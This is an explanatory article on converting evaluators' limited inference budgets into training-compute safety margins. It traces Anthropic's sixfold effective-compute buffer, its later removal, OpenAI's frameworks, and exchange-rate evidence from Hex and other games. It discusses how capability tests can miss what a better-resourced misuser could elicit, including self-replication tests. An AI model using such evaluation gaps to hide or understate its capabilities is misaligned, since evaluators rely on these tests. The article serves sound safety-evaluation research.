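# Training–inference compute exchange rates as a basis for capability safety margins

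## Why a test on a small budget needs a margin

A compute margin is an allowance that an evaluator adds to the result of a safety test on an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The evaluator can run the model for only a limited time on each task, but someone who wants to misuse it may run it for much longer on a single task and get further. The margin expresses this difference as a multiple of training computation. With a margin of 100, the evaluator treats the model as if its developer had trained it with 100 times as much computation. This makes sense only if computation at run time can substitute for computation during training, and if someone has measured how well it does.

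### Training, inference and what the tests decide

To train a model, a developer repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, on the basis of examples. A language model first learns to predict text (pre-training) and is then refined through methods such as reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers (post-training). Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in both stages. Models have tended to improve predictably as training compute grew, so regulators use it as a rough proxy for capability. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, sets additional requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

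Inference means running the finished model. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing each token takes about two FLOP for every weight in the model, an approximation used in *Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery* (2026). Training takes about three times as much compute per token because the developer also has to compute how each weight should change, as the research organisation Epoch AI notes in *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁵ FLOP. Running it on a task for one million tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, fifty million times less. Ten times more inference on a single task is still a small amount of compute, while almost no one can afford ten times more training.

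A user can use extra inference compute by letting the model reason at greater length before it answers, or by sampling many answers and keeping the best. A scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory, repeated attempts or several cooperating copies, can keep it working on a task for hours. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports particularly large gains from added inference on complex reasoning tasks in mathematics, software engineering and science.

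A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, for example by building a biological weapon or attacking computer networks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the safety policies of twelve companies and finds that nine set capability thresholds. When test results indicate that a model is approaching a threshold, the developer has to add safeguards against misuse and protect the model's weights from theft. If it cannot, most of the policies commit it to withholding the model or halting development. A developer may therefore release a dangerous model without those safeguards if a test misses the capability.

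Some of these policies already acknowledge that the tester has fewer resources than the attacker. Anthropic's policy calls for tests with "enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers" but doesn't specify how to extrapolate. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability, as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

### Two readings of a failed test

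A model that fails a task after one million tokens scores zero, whatever the reason for the failure. It may lack the ability, in which case another hundred million tokens would change nothing, or it may have been on the way to a solution when the budget ran out.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models with larger token budgets than evaluations usually allow. Published evaluations typically allow about 16,000 tokens per task on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, 64,000 on the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam and one million on FrontierMath. The researchers raised the limits to between 5 and 30 million, and on several benchmarks the models kept improving well past the usual limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a more extreme case, The Last Ones, a simulated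 attack on a computer network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model that AISI tested could complete it on fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded every model as failing, including those that could finish with a larger budget.

Some evidence suggests that a larger budget would add little. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) compared simulated limits between 10,000 and 5 million tokens for two models, and going from 2.5 to 5 million made almost no difference. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, only 19% of the failed runs had reached the 2.5 million limit, which suggests that most failures came from missing ability rather than a tight budget. Still, a doubling is small compared with what a determined misuser might add, and a run can end early because of how the evaluator set it up. McFadyen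 and colleagues prompted their models to continue after each answer and allowed up to 999 submissions. They warn that turn limits, timeouts and poor handling of long texts can all make performance level off when it would otherwise have kept rising.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security firm Irregular, recommends testing with more tokens, but an evaluator has to divide its budget among many tasks and runs. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues ran 100 tasks ten times each with a cap of 30 million tokens per run, or up to 30 billion tokens for each model. A misuser with the same total budget and a single task could use all 30 billion on that task, 1,000 times the cap on each of the evaluator's runs. This ratio of what a misuser could spend on a task to what the evaluator spent is the budget shortfall,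 and it can be large even when their total budgets are equal. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford considers still larger factors, such as 100,000, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) for someone who cares about only a few important tasks.

### The exchange rate

Converting a budget shortfall into training compute requires knowing which combinations of training and inference compute give the same performance. An equal-performance curve shows these combinations by joining the points at which models reach the same score on a task. Training compute is on one axis and inference compute on the other, both in orders of magnitude (OOM), where one OOM is a factor of ten. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, describes these curves as L-shaped. Along the bend, a model can make up for less training with more inference. On the arms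 of the L, one kind of compute has stopped helping, so the trade no longer works. The inference budget at which a given model stops improving is its saturation point. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, the range over which the trade works often spans a few OOM.

The exchange rate is the slope of the curve along that stretch. It gives the OOM of training compute *T* that one extra OOM of inference compute *I* replaces at equal performance:

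$$r = -\frac{\Delta \log_{10} T}{\Delta \log_{10} I}$$

In Epoch AI's description of the same trade, a developer gives up β orders of magnitude of training compute and makes up for it with α orders of magnitude more inference compute, so the rate is β/α. This rate is a slope and can change along the curve, so a rate measured at small budgets may not hold at large ones.

The exchange rate is easy to apply backwards because researchers often publish its inverse, the amount of inference compute that training compute replaces. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) reports that in the board game Hex, a tenfold increase in training compute replaces about a 15-fold increase in inference compute. Since log₁₀ 15 ≈ 1.18, 1 OOM of training is worth 1.18 OOM of inference. The exchange rate is therefore 1/1.18, or about 0.85, which means that 1 OOM of inference is worth 0.85 OOM of training,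 a factor of seven. For a 1,000-fold (3 OOM) shortfall in inference compute, the correct conversion gives 2.55 OOM of training, a factor of about 355. Multiplying by 1.18 instead would give a factor of almost 3,400.

### Tokens, FLOP or dollars

For one model at a fixed price, it hardly matters whether compute is measured in tokens, FLOP or dollars, because 1,000 times as many tokens means roughly 1,000 times as many FLOP and 1,000 times the bill. These ratios are approximate because the computation per token grows with the length of the text the model refers back to, and moving data in and out of memory creates overhead. *UniScale* (2026) adds terms for both. The unit matters more for an exchange rate, which compares two different models, because the one with more training is usually larger and costs more per token.

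In an invented example, the larger of two models has ten times the training compute and about 3.2 times as many weights, and the smaller one needs 15 times as many tokens to match it. Counted in tokens, the rate is again 0.85. But the smaller model uses about 3.2 times less compute per token, so it needs only 4.7 times as much inference in FLOP, or 0.68 OOM, and the rate is about 1.5. Both rates are correct. The token rate measures how much more training would do the same job on the same number of tokens. The FLOP rate holds computation fixed instead, so the comparison model gets fewer tokens. An evaluator who caps tokens should use the token rate.

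A rate in dollars would also shift whenever a developer changed its prices, even if no model changed. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) caps its tests at 1, 5, 10 and 50 dollars per task because models differ in price and in how they divide text into tokens. Under the low caps, an expensive model such as Claude Fable 5 gets very few tokens. At the 50-dollar cap, the models used 64.7% of their budget on average. An evaluator who treated the cap as the amount spent would therefore understate the shortfall, though only by about 0.2 OOM.

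An exchange rate also needs to specify which kind of training it covers. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, a rate of 2, which is well above the figures for training as a whole. The estimate comes mainly from two panels of one OpenAI chart for o1. A hundredfold increase in inference raised the score on a mathematics competition from around 20% to around 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the returns to reinforcement learning might be higher, which would lower the rate.

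### From shortfall to margin

Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, February 2025) gives a rule of thumb for pre-training: one extra order of magnitude of inference often improves performance as much as 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude of pre-training. For quick estimates, Ord uses 0.7. An October restatement gives the same range as factors, with ten times more inference equivalent to 3 to 10 times more pre-training, and adds that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. The rule is good enough for a first estimate, but it summarizes older work, Jones's Hex experiments and a 2023 Epoch AI survey, that did not measure dangerous capabilities.

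With a rate in hand, an evaluator can build a compute margin in three steps:

1. Measure the budget shortfall. In the example above it was 1,000, or 3 OOM.
2. Multiply by the exchange rate. At 0.7 this gives 2.1 OOM, a factor of about 126. Across Ord's range it runs from 1.5 OOM (a factor of 32) to 3 OOM (a factor of 1,000).
3. Ask what a model with that much more training could do on the evaluator's own budget, and whether that would be dangerous.

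The multiplication holds only up to the saturation point. If the model in the example stopped improving beyond ten times the evaluator's budget, only 1 OOM of the shortfall would count, and the margin would shrink from a factor of 126 to a factor of 5. Knowing where a model saturates therefore matters about as much as knowing the rate.

Evaluators state the margin in effective compute, which is the training compute needed to reach the same capability with a fixed, older set of training methods. Otherwise, a developer who found a better method could use up the margin without using more compute. Anthropic's 2023 policy included a sixfold buffer in effective compute.

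The hardest part is working out what the better-trained model could do, because often no such model exists yet. Ord cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the compute for pre-training language models grew about fivefold a year between 2020 and 2024. At that pace, growth by a factor of 126 takes about three years. Effective compute grows faster because training methods also improve, but the evaluator would still have to judge a model that its developer may not build for a year or more.

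## Anthropic's 2023 policy: a safety buffer measured in effective compute

In September 2023, Anthropic included a compute margin in version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2023), which committed the company to pause training or delay a release whenever its models became too capable for its safety measures. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels and placed Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Anthropic promised to have stronger security in place before it trained such a model, so it needed tests that would give a warning some way before a model reached level 3.

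### How the interval and the buffer fit together

Serious tests take weeks of work, so a developer can't test a model continuously, and training may go on during the tests. Anthropic therefore planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would design the tests to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute level it was worried about.

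Suppose that danger begins at 600 units of effective compute, so that the tests should give a warning from 100 units. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model at 99 units and sees nothing. The next test comes at 396 units and gives the warning. The model can then still grow by about half before it reaches 600. For a buffer *b* and an interval *k*, the room left in the worst case is

$$\frac{b}{k} = \frac{6}{4} = 1.5$$

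or 0.18 OOM. Anthropic wanted this room so that training could continue safely while the tests ran. On constant hardware, growth by half takes half as long as the run has already lasted, so a run that reached the test after 60 days would leave 30 days for testing. A fourfold buffer would have left no time at all.

The buffer was also meant to cover gains made after training, as developers and users find better ways to fine-tune a model, prompt it or connect it to tools. Anthropic planned to repeat its tests every three months to catch such gains, and expected that the buffer would make it rare to have to withdraw a released model that proved more capable than the tests had indicated. In a later version of the policy, the company informally estimated these gains at a factor of three a year, or about 1.3 over three months. Multiplied by a fourfold increase in effective compute from training,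 that gives about 5.3, which is just inside the buffer and leaves little room for training that continues during the tests.

The factor of six was also an upper limit. If a test was triggered more than six times too early, and the model turned out not to be close to the next level, Anthropic would replace the test with a less cautious one.

Anthropic's only stated reason for choosing a sixfold buffer was that it is larger than the fourfold interval between tests. The company did not consider how far a misuser with a bigger inference budget could take the model, or use an exchange rate to set the buffer. At Ord's rate of 0.7, the whole buffer would cover a misuser with about 13 times the inference compute used in testing, but most of the buffer was already needed for the testing interval and post-training gains.

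It is also unclear whether the tests ever produced a sixfold buffer. For the self-replication tests, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, and the warning came when the model passed at least half of the tasks. The company called this a conservative mark, chosen to create the buffer, but gave no calculation linking half of the tasks to a factor of six. Elsewhere in the document, it defined level 3 itself as a 50% success rate on these tasks. Read literally, the document set the warning at the level 3 threshold, which left no buffer. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a critic made the related complaint that the company described the level 3 threshold as a mere "yellow line", or early warning, when it reported its tests of Claude 3 Opus. A reply to the post called this a difference in terminology.

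### A thousand dollars per attempt

Anthropic had a separate rule for inference in the self-replication tests. Each attempt at a task could use up to about $1,000 of inference, and the evaluators could stop earlier if the model was clearly making no progress. Anthropic set the limit to match the cost of a human expert working on the task for eight hours, which implies a wage of $125 an hour. If Anthropic knew of a way to get more from the same inference spending but had not yet implemented it, it would raise the limit. For example, a known technique that halved the cost of running the model would raise the limit to $2,000.

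This adjustment is a small margin in itself, and it needs no exchange rate because it concerns only inference. However, it covers only improvements the evaluator already knows about and does not allow for a misuser who spends more. The ten tries help somewhat, because one success was enough and the model therefore effectively had up to $10,000 for each task. A misuser who can tell a working result from a failed one could use repeated attempts in the same way, so the budget shortfall should then be measured from $10,000. For a task that needs one long, unbroken effort, $1,000 is the better starting point.

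An expert's wage is a sensible benchmark for ordinary work, since few customers would pay a model more than they would pay a person, but it fits misuse less well. In Filan's interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, METR's founder suggested that the world may be safer partly because it is hard to recruit large numbers of skilled people cheaply for a destructive cause. Someone who can't hire an expert at any normal wage might pay many times that wage to use a model. Barnes also thought that the most realistic test of a threat might be a task lasting several weeks, with "thousands or tens of thousands of dollars" of inference. By that standard, Anthropic's limit was low even for 2023-style models.

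### What effective compute can and cannot measure

Anthropic's definition of effective compute held both pre-training and fine-tuning techniques fixed, which makes models from different years comparable. If a developer doubles its raw training compute and also finds a method that makes each operation three times as effective, its effective compute grows sixfold.

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic estimated that the compute used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Better training algorithms added a factor of 2.8 a year and post-training improvements the informal factor of three, so effective compute grew about 35-fold a year. At that pace, effective compute quadruples in less than five months, while raw compute takes almost a year.

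Nobody can observe effective compute directly. In 2023, Anthropic proposed to track it through measures such as cross-entropy loss on a test set, which shows how poorly a model predicts text that it has not seen. In outline, a developer trains models of several sizes with the old methods and plots their loss against compute, which gives a curve *L₀(C)*. It then measures the new model's loss *L* and reads off how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach it:

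$$C_{\text{eff}} = L_0^{-1}(L)$$

Estimating effective compute from loss requires precise measurement because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If, for illustration, loss were proportional to *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁵, a fourfold rise in compute would lower it by 6.7% and a sixfold rise by 8.6%. The difference between Anthropic's fourfold interval and its sixfold buffer would then be about 2% of the loss, and a 1% error in measuring loss would shift the estimate of effective compute by about 22%.

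Even a perfect measurement might be a poor guide to danger, because loss is an average over all kinds of text and a hazardous skill may depend on a small part of it. Removing every virology paper from the training data would hardly change the average, though the model might lose much of what made it dangerous in biology. Barnes told Filan that researchers have good scaling laws for loss on web text but don't know how that loss relates to risk. In Barnes's view, they lack a scale for the dangerous capability itself, on which one step means the same near the bottom as near the top. By 2025, Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of datasets closer to the capabilities of concern, such as coding and science. It still described the measurement as an open research question and warned that it might replace the metric altogether.

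Reinforcement learning causes a different problem. It doesn't train a model to predict text, so the model can become much better at solving problems while its loss stays the same. Anthropic's original definition counts such gains because it covers fine-tuning, but measuring loss would miss them. The company tracked post-training improvements by the number of months that had passed because, as it explained in 2025, it had no metric for them. This works tolerably well while progress is steady, but it fails when a new method brings several years' worth of gains at once, which is when a buffer would matter most.

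A developer could try to avoid the problem by using task scores instead of loss, estimating how much more training the old methods would need to match the new model's score. For some tasks there may be no answer, because the old methods would fail at any scale. For the rest, the answer depends on how many tokens the model may use. With ten times as many tokens, the same model gets a higher score and so a higher effective compute. At Ord's rate of 0.7, the increase is about fivefold, more than the fourfold rise that required Anthropic to test again. This increase would not trigger a test, because it involves no new training, and the quarterly re-test would also miss it if it used the old token budget. A figure for effective compute therefore needs a stated inference budget, but Anthropic's 2023 policy never connected the two, although it contained both.

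### How the buffer disappeared

Anthropic followed the testing schedule fairly closely. It reported in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* that it tested models before release once they had reached four times the compute of the last tested model, and re-tested its most capable model every three months. A review in October 2024 found that one round of tests had finished three days late.

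In the same review, published on its policy page, Anthropic reported a more serious problem with the buffer. In one domain, it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the sixfold distance. It could not predict a buffer with any confidence using its existing techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic judged the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

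The review also found that some of the tests meant to leave a sixfold buffer in effective compute below the danger line had omitted basic elicitation techniques. Anthropic gave two examples, best-of-N (keeping the best of several answers) and chain-of-thought prompting (having the model reason in writing first), which are both simple ways to use more inference compute. The company considered it unlikely that the tests had seriously underestimated the models.

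Version 2.0, which took effect the same month, dropped the sixfold buffer because, according to the changelog, the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently how large the buffer needed to be. Anthropic kept the fourfold interval but now allowed six months of post-training improvements between full assessments, up from three, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Anthropic informally estimates that six months of such improvements raise effective compute by a factor of about 1.7. Combined with a fourfold rise in training compute, that gives a factor of about 6.9, so in the worst case effective compute could have grown by more than the old buffer between assessments.

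Anthropic replaced the buffer with two broader requirements. Its evaluators had to match the efforts they expected from potential adversaries and informally estimate how further training and research would change the results. If a model was just below a threshold, the officer responsible for the policy could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold step.

For a budget shortfall, the first of these requirements is in theory better than a fixed buffer, because an evaluator who matches the attacker's budget has no shortfall to convert. But Anthropic didn't say how large that budget was, and an evaluator who can't match it still has to extrapolate. The old policy also specified a factor of six, so Anthropic could find that it had failed to establish that buffer, and had to say so publicly. Under the new wording, an outsider would find it much harder to show that an informal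 estimate had fallen short.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026), a complete rewrite, replaced the fourfold interval with Risk Reports. Anthropic publishes these every three to six months, and they cover all of its publicly released models. Between reports, it publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those already covered, though it does not quantify that phrase. Anthropic explained that it could not yet specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold, and recommended instead that developers make a strong argument for safety, in whatever form the evidence allows.

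Four revisions followed by July 2026, and none restored the buffer. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains no compute interval and no required distance between a tested model and a threshold. It also lacks version 2's commitment to give evaluators enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers. Effective compute still appears in a footnote about AI that speeds up AI research, but there it measures the speed of the whole field, so it can't serve as a safety margin for a single model. If normal progress in a year means three times more compute and three times better algorithms, a ninefold "effective scaleup", then twice the normal rate would mean a factor of 81.

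Version 3.4 contains some figures that an evaluator could use to set an inference budget. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons concerns well-resourced teams, and its example is a programme with "millions of dollars available" and support from recent PhD graduates. If such a team spent one million dollars on inference for a single task, it would spend 1,000 times the 2023 limit of $1,000 per attempt. One way to meet the threshold for automated AI research is for models to replace all of the company's research staff at no more than five times a competitive cost. The 2023 policy made a similar comparison with an expert's wage, but used it to limit the test rather than to define the capability.

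### Margins without a number

OpenAI also used effective compute at first. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published three months after Anthropic's policy, called for evaluations as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including after every increase in effective compute of more than twofold and every major algorithmic breakthrough. Including breakthroughs was useful because a new method can raise a model's capability between two scheduled tests. Over a 64-fold rise in effective compute, a twofold interval means six rounds of testing, while Anthropic's fourfold interval means three. A shorter interval reduces the possible overshoot, so OpenAI could have used a smaller buffer, but it didn't set one. It planned to forecast when a model would reach a higher level of risk and prepare safeguards in time. The framework did not define effective compute or explain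 how to measure it.

OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* does refer to margins. It describes how the company meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI incorporates "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether a remaining risk is acceptable, but the framework gives no size or unit for them. Its one example is that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

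Version 2 of Anthropic's policy had the same rule. The rule places the burden of proof on the developer and works for any kind of uncertainty, including kinds that can't be expressed in compute. Its weakness is that someone still has to decide when a test has ruled a capability out. If a model fails every task on a budget of $1,000, an evaluator may see nothing ambiguous in the result and add no margin for a misuser who can spend more. A compute margin would at least force the evaluator to quantify that difference, but this would require a measured exchange rate, and Anthropic's factor of six was never based on one.

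## Hex: the first measured exchange rate

Jones (2021) had already measured such an exchange rate when Anthropic wrote its policy, though only for the board game Hex. Jones trained small AI players and tested how far a longer search before each move could make up for less training.

Game programmers had known for decades that search can compensate for a lack of knowledge. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), IBM's chess computer Deep Blue relied on handwritten rules of thumb but examined over one hundred million positions per second. In *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997) graphed the trade-off between search and knowledge for chess, Othello and checkers. They did not measure knowledge in compute, so their graph gives no exchange rate.

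### The game and its players

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. One player tries to connect the top and bottom edges with an unbroken chain of stones, and the other tries to connect the left and right edges. There are no draws, and the first player can always win with perfect play. The rules work on a board of any size, so researchers can make the game harder by enlarging the board.

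Jones's players used AlphaZero, a DeepMind method in which a neural network learns a game by playing against itself. For any position, the network estimates which moves look promising and who is likely to win. A tree search uses these estimates to look ahead. It follows a promising line of play to a position it has not yet examined, evaluates that position with the network, and uses the result to update the estimates for the earlier moves on the line. Each new position adds a node to the tree. If a promising move turns out to allow a strong reply, its estimate falls and the search turns to other moves. With a single node, the player does not look ahead and chooses its move using only the network's initial estimates.

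Training uses the same search. The network plays a game against itself, searching before every move, and then adjusts its weights so that its initial estimates come closer to what the search found. The next search therefore starts from better estimates.

Jones compared players by Elo rating, the system used in chess. If player *i* is rated Δ points above player *j*, its expected score per game is

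$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

A lead of 120 rating points gives an expected score of about two-thirds, and a lead of 500 gives about 95%. Such ratings normally show only how players compare with one another. Jones anchored them to MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on small boards, and set perfect play at zero, so a rating also shows how far a player falls short of it.

### Five hundred points for ten times the training

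Jones trained about 200 models of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved about 2,800 snapshots of them during training. Each snapshot played with a search of 64 nodes per move, as in training.

For each board size, Jones then found the highest rating any snapshot reached at each level of training compute. This rating barely rises at first, then climbs by about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in compute until it levels off at perfect play. Larger boards need more compute to reach the same level, but their curves have much the same shape. Jones mainly wanted to show that experiments on small boards can predict results on larger ones.

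### How the trade-off was measured

The exchange rate came from a further experiment, in which Jones varied the search. Snapshots from the 9×9 board played with anything from 1 to 512 nodes per move. To read an exchange rate off the results, one proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a rating, for example 500 Elo below perfect play.
2. For each snapshot, find the smallest search with which it reaches that rating. A strong snapshot may need only one node, while a weak one may fall short even with 512.
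3. Plot the successful snapshots by training compute and search compute, both on logarithmic scales, and draw a line through those that need the least.

This line is an equal-performance curve. Jones repeated the procedure for other ratings and found nearly straight lines with a similar slope. Each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the compute needed during play by a factor of about 15, which gives the rate of 0.85.

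Training compute can replace search compute only within limits. Once a network is good enough to reach the chosen rating with a single node, further training can't save any more search. Adding search also eventually stops helping. As the search grows from 1 to 512 nodes, each snapshot's rating follows an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid), rising slowly, then steeply, then leveling off, after which a higher rating requires a better network.

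Jones's straight lines pass through many different networks, with the best one chosen for each combination of budgets. A misuser usually has one model and can only move along that model's S-curve. This difference hardly matters when an evaluator applies the rate to a small increase in search, but for a large increase the straight line overstates the benefit.

Jones also tested only a narrow range of search sizes, up to eight times the standard 64 nodes. The earlier example of a 1,000-fold shortfall therefore applies the Hex rate far beyond anything Jones tested from that starting point.

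Jones also counted compute during play in FLOP, so 0.85 is a FLOP rate. The rate per node, which corresponds to a token rate, must be lower. A rough estimate is possible with a result for Connect Four from Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*: the best network size grows as training compute to the power 0.62. If the same holds for Hex, ten times the training goes with a network about 4.2 times larger, and the 15-fold saving in FLOP becomes a 63-fold saving in nodes. The rate is then

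$$r_{\text{node}} \approx \frac{1}{\log_{10} 63} \approx 0.56$$

Both figures lie within the 0.5 to 1 range that Ord gave in the Forethought essay, but they lead to different margins. An eightfold increase in search is equivalent to about six times the training compute at a rate of 0.85, and about three times at 0.56.

### Why so little search can replace so much training

In board games too, a single use of a trained model takes very little compute compared with its training. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained an AlphaZero-style chess player with an estimated 100 billion search steps. At its deepest setting, the finished player uses 100,000 steps per move, a millionth of the training total. It seems odd that multiplying the compute used per move by 15 should improve play as much as multiplying the training compute by ten.

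Jones's explanation is that training must make the network better across all the positions it might meet, most of which will never occur in a given game, while search only has to find a good move in the position on the board. This accounts well for why training takes so much more compute than search in absolute terms. It doesn't explain why the factor is 15 rather than, say, 5 or 50, so it gives little help in predicting the rate for another task.

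Jones also offers a toy model of why strength grows with compute. Two players draw random numbers, as many as their compute allows, and whoever holds the highest number wins. Every draw is equally likely to be the highest, so a player with compute *C₁* beats one with *C₂* with probability

$$P = \frac{C_1}{C_1 + C_2}$$

In Hex, Jones found that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins roughly two-thirds of the time. One could imagine that each player has a pool of strategies that grows with its compute, and that the player with the better strategy wins.

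The toy model fits only approximately, since it implies a gain of 400 Elo for ten times the compute rather than the measured 500. At the measured rate, a player with twice the compute wins about 70% of the time. The model also has only one kind of compute and never saturates, because another draw always has some chance of beating all the earlier ones. It plausibly describes the steep middle part of the curve, but an evaluator can't use it to work out how training and search trade off or where that tradeoff stops.

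### What makes Hex a favourable case

Search works unusually well in Hex because a computer can use the exact rules to simulate any line of moves without error and with almost no compute, and the winner at the end is unambiguous. Someone planning a cyberattack has no such simulator of the target.

The simulator may not have to be exact. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model trained on written records of board positions and used to guide a tree search. In chess, the model kept track of the board itself, without a game engine, and a search of 2,000 simulations still raised its rating by 340 Elo. But it predicted the next position correctly in more than 99% of cases, which seems very unlikely for a less orderly problem. In Hex, the model had not been trained well enough to keep track of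 the board, so a game engine did that. Its Hex rating rose from 713 without search to 1,048 with 500 simulations, although some of the gain probably came from a better method of turning the model's predictions into scores.

Hex also has a single measure of success. A slightly better player wins slightly more games, so even small gains from search raise the player's rating.

Training and inference compute are closely linked in AlphaZero because the network learns from the results of searches and learns to guide the same search it later uses in play. Almost all the training compute goes into generating games through search. In their AlphaZero experiments, Neumann and Gros counted about 2,000 runs of the network to generate games for every step that adjusted its weights. Training in Hex is therefore largely search done in advance, with the results stored in the network. Pre-training a language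 model on text is a different activity from having it reason through a problem, so there is no obvious reason why training and inference compute should trade at the same rate for language models as in Hex.

### Evidence from other games

The exchange rate depends on what each kind of compute is worth. If ten times more training adds *a* Elo with the search held fixed, and ten times more search adds *b* Elo with the training held fixed, then

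$$r = \frac{b}{a}$$

Neumann and Gros measured *a* for Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces on a board with rotating quarters. They trained hundreds of AlphaZero players for each game and found that playing strength grew as training compute to the power 0.55 in both. Ten times the compute therefore added 220 Elo, less than half of Jones's figure. They could not explain the difference, but suggested that the games or the shape of the networks might be responsible. If search improved play by the same amount in all three games, the exchange rate in Connect Four and Pentago would be more than twice as high as in Hex.

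Neumann and Gros's main experiments can't settle this because every player used 300 search steps, both in training and in play. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) extended the work to Oware and checkers with the same fixed search. In a side experiment on Connect Four, Neumann and Gros gave fully trained networks of different sizes the same compute per move, so the smallest could take up to 100 times as many search steps as the largest. Larger networks still won, up to a size where they could take too few steps. With more compute per move, that size was larger. This is consistent with Jones's result, but the networks had all trained until further training stopped helping, so the experiment doesn't show how much training the extra search replaced.

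Other studies confirm that the gains from search level off, but at very different points. *AlphaDDA* (2021) found that a trained AlphaZero player stopped improving at about 40 simulations per move in Connect Four and about 200 in Othello. *AlphaViT* (2024) found that a tree search without a network kept improving up to 1,600 simulations in Connect Four on a larger board, and that going to 6,400 added only about 30 Elo. Some of this levelling off may come from the game rather than the player. Neumann and Gros's best Connect Four players were within ten points of a perfect player, which leaves little for more search to add.

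Harder games leave more room. In Go, search added around 2,000 Elo to the network of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). Braun's chess player shows how such a gain builds up:

| Search steps per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

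The last tenfold increase in steps brought less than a third of the gain from the increase from 100 to 1,000, although it used a hundred times as much compute. If *a* stayed the same, the exchange rate would have fallen in the same proportion, and a margin based on the rate at small budgets would be far too wide.

Braun also trained a network 13 times smaller on data from the larger one's games. Against the same opponent, the small network needed roughly 50 times as many search steps to match the large one's performance with 1,000. This is a trade between search and network size, since the small network benefited from the large one's training. Even so, the small network with 100,000 steps played well below the level the large one reached with 10,000.

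## Epoch AI's 2023 survey: five techniques and their limits

Jones's exchange rate covers one technique, tree search, in one game. *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos, 2023), a survey by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson at Epoch AI, was the first attempt to compare rates across techniques. It appeared in July 2023, two months before Anthropic's policy, and drew largely on other researchers' published results.

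As a rule of thumb, the survey expects each technique to save about 1 OOM of either training or inference compute in exchange for somewhat more than 1 OOM of the other. The exchange rate, measured in OOMs of training per OOM of inference, is therefore slightly below 1 when someone adds inference to save training and slightly above 1 when a developer adds training to save inference. A misuser adds inference, so a compute margin should use the lower rate.

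### How each technique moves compute

Two of the techniques use more compute in training so that the finished model needs less to run. In overtraining, which the survey also calls model scaling, a developer trains a smaller model on more text than would be efficient if only training compute mattered. In pruning, the developer trains a large network and then removes the weights that contribute least.

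The other three techniques use more compute at inference: tree search (as in the game Hex), repeated sampling of answers, and chain of thought, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers.

None of these trades continues indefinitely, so Villalobos and Atkinson defined a span of efficient exchange, the part of an equal-performance curve where saving a little more of one kind of compute requires less than six times as much of the other, measured in orders of magnitude. Across this span, the exchange rate falls from 6 to 1/6. At the lower limit, ten times more inference compute is worth only about 1.5 times more training compute. The number six is a convention, but some cut-off is necessary because the curves bend gradually.

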